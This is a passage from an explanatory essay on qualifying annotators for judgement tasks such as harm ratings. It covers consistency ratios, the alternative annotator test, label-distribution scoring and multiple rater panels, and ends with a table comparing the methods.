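Adjusting for item difficulty helps when candidates have labelled different items, because a person who received the hard ones shouldn't look worse for it. *AGORA* (2026), which combines the scores of AI judges with unequal reliability, notes that Dawid–Skene sorts items into fixed classes, a poor fit when quality varies continuously. Neither approach can reveal that the whole group is wrong.

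### Consistency and discrimination

A tester can also learn something from one candidate alone, by repeating some items later in the test. A careful rater should give similar scores to the same item and different scores to items that really differ. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) ratio combines the two:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

One way to measure discrimination is to take the variance of a rater's average scores for different items. Inconsistency is then the variance between the rater's repeated scores for the same item. In this example, four raters each score the harmfulness of the same four answers twice, on a scale from 0 to 100.

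| Rater | Harmless joke | Lock-picking guide | Stalking advice | Bomb recipe | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 18, 22 | 38, 42 | 58, 62 | 78, 82 | 83 |
| K | 86, 90 | 88, 92 | 88, 92 | 90, 94 | 0.3 |
| L | 0, 40 | 20, 60 | 40, 80 | 60, 100 | 0.8 |
| M | 78, 82 | 58, 62 | 38, 42 | 18, 22 | 83 |

Evaluators J and K are equally consistent, but K gives nearly everything the same score. L separates the answers as widely as J on average, but scores them inconsistently. The ratio correctly ranks K and L far below J. This is an advantage over filters that reward only consistency, which can raise harm scores by keeping people who call everything harmful.

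The main objection is that evaluators can get a high CWS while being wrong. M thinks jokes are dangerous and bomb recipes are not, and has the same ratio as J. Someone who scored each answer by counting its words would get an even higher ratio, because an answer's word count never changes. A high CWS is therefore not enough to qualify anyone, although a very low one is a good reason to look more closely.

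Evidence on whether the ratio identifies experts is discouraging. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly and were unrelated to flight experience. It seems more likely that the ratio missed something the pilots had learned than that flying teaches people little about judging weather risks.

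Another check is to use pairs of contradictory claims, as Gorbett and colleagues did with AI models, though this misses many errors. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted.

If candidates remember their first answer to a repeated item, the test measures memory, so the tester should space the repeats and change superficial details such as names. The ratio also depends on the items, since very different answers are easy to tell apart. Testers can therefore compare ratios only between candidates who rated the same set.

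### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a test for deciding whether a language model may replace human annotators. An organisation could use the same procedure for a human candidate. Its main advantage is that the existing annotators' disagreement with each other determines how much agreement a candidate needs.

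The test requires at least three experts and usually 50 to 100 items. The organisation leaves out one expert at a time and checks, item by item, whether the candidate or the absent expert agrees with more of the remaining experts. Let ρ_c be the share of items on which the candidate does at least as well as the absent expert, and ρ_e the share on which the expert does at least as well as the candidate. Ties count towards both. The hypotheses are

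H0: ρ_c ≤ ρ_e − ε

H1: ρ_c > ρ_e − ε

where ε is a tolerance, the amount by which the candidate may fall short. A paired t-test decides whether the data are strong enough to reject H0. The organisation repeats this for every expert and applies a correction for running several tests. The candidate passes if the test rejects H0 for at least half of the experts.

Suppose a test has 100 items. Against the first expert, the candidate does better on 10, the expert does better on 14, and they tie on 76. Ties count for both, so ρ_c is 0.86 and ρ_e is 0.90. With a tolerance of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.11, which is too high to show that the candidate is within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.15, the p-value is about 0.014, which is low enough. If the results against two other experts are the same, the candidate passes with the larger tolerance and fails with the smaller one.

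The choice of tolerance therefore matters as much as any cutoff. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the tolerance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. They suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. These values reflect how much money and effort a language model saves, which is greatest when it replaces an expert. This reasoning doesn't apply to a new human rater who costs about as much as the old ones, so an organisation that certifies people should probably use a smaller tolerance and more items.

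Calderon and colleagues also prove that the ideal candidate in a task with fixed categories is one who always predicts the experts' majority answer, even when that answer is wrong. Rare categories are also a problem. In one dataset, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency, so someone who always gave the top score would pass. The paper recommends giving more weight to items from the rarer categories.

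The test needs experts who have labelled many of the same items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators each rated only ten pairs, which was too little data for informative individual comparisons. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for such cases. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the candidate's label, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. For example, if the humans' alpha is 0.60, the mixed group's alpha must be reliably above 0.56. About 100 items are often enough.

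AI models passed in 95 of 201 pairings with datasets when Omar and colleagues used each model's best prompting method. One dataset, made up of photographs, also had verified labels. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is the best evidence that such a test can select for accuracy, but people labeled 94% of the photographs correctly, so there were few human errors that a model could be rewarded for sharing.

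Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that the candidate shares with the human annotators. They ran a simulation in which everyone had the same bias, and less accurate candidates still passed less than 5% of the time. That is reassuring about careless candidates, but the simulation didn't test how a candidate without the bias would do.

### The spread of answers and several panels

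When experts legitimately disagree, an organisation can keep all their answers instead of reducing them to one. If six of ten experts call an output unsafe and four call it safe, the simplest method gives a candidate 0.6 points for "unsafe" and 0.4 for "safe". This penalises dissenters less than a single correct answer would, but a candidate still scores highest by always choosing the majority answer.

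Another option is to have candidates estimate what share of people would call the output unsafe, and to subtract the square of their error from their score. If the true share is 60%, an estimate of 60% loses nothing and an estimate of 100% loses 0.16 points. This rewards people who understand that others disagree. But it measures how well they predict other people's opinions, which is a different skill from forming their own. It would be more suitable for evaluators who have to summarise public reactions than for those whose own preferences the developer wants to record.

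A third method accepts any answer that a reasonable share of experts gave, say one in five. It works well for tasks with many possible labels. With only two labels, it would accept both answers on almost every disputed item, so only the clear items would affect the result.

These methods need many experts. If 60% of all experts would call an output unsafe, the share in a sample of ten has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, compared with 7 in a sample of 50. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that the number needed also depends on the purpose. With three annotators per item, models trained on the labels were 81% of the way to their limit on one measure of how closely they matched the spread of human answers, but only 51% of the way on a measure of whether they could tell which items divide people. Progress on the two measures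 became indistinguishable at 50 annotators.

An organisation can instead form several panels with different backgrounds or views and score the candidate against each. Suppose two panels disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no items. A candidate who shares the first panel's outlook and matches its answers 92% of the time will match the second panel's about 75% of the time. With a cutoff of 85%, the candidate passes if agreement with either panel is enough, but fails if the organisation averages the two scores.

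Letting candidates pass with any panel gives weak ones extra chances, much as retakes do, so the cutoff should be slightly higher.

Omar and colleagues tried the stricter rule on AI models using DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the test pooled all the raters, but only one passed separately in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed in the Latinx group. The stricter rule makes sense for a single model that will judge on everyone's behalf. Applying it to each human candidate would be a mistake, because the organisation needs a variety of views across its whole team, and a person who sincerely holds one view can't also agree with people who hold the opposite one.

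Using multiple panels can't fix a factual error. If one panel believes a dangerous drug combination is safe, accepting its answers as another perspective would certify people who share the mistake.

### Facts, policies and values compared

| Method | Factual judgements | Policy judgements | Value judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently verified items | The best choice where a check exists | Only for rules a machine or document can settle | Not suitable |
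| Blind appeal | Good, if the judge can examine the evidence | The best choice, if the judge applies the written policy | Can identify defensible answers, but can't choose between them |
| Dawid–Skene | Useful if errors are independent | Useful, but learns a common misreading of the rule | Counts minority views as errors |
| Repeated items and CWS | Finds erratic raters | Finds erratic raters | Helps show whether a rater has a settled view |
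| Alternative annotator test | Sets a realistic standard, but rewards shared errors | Good for matching experienced staff | Favours the majority |
| Spread of answers or several panels | Risks accepting wrong answers | Shows where the policy is unclear | The best choice |

When an appeal concerns a policy judgement, the judge should be someone with the authority to interpret the policy, even though that person works for the company. An outsider might choose the answer that seems wiser instead of the one the policy supports, which the label is supposed to record. If the judge can't decide from the written text, the company needs to rewrite the rule before testing anyone on it.

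Many tasks combine all three kinds of judgement. Suppose a chatbot tells a user how to taper off an antidepressant. Whether the schedule is medically sound is a factual question, and whether the chatbot may give one at all is a question of policy. Whether the reply is too blunt for someone in distress depends on values. A candidate who gives only an overall rating could fail because of any one of these judgements, or pass by making two mistakes that cancel out. If the test has a separate question for each, the organisation can check the answer about the schedule against clinical guidelines, allow an appeal on the policy answer, and compare the answer about tone with those of several panels.
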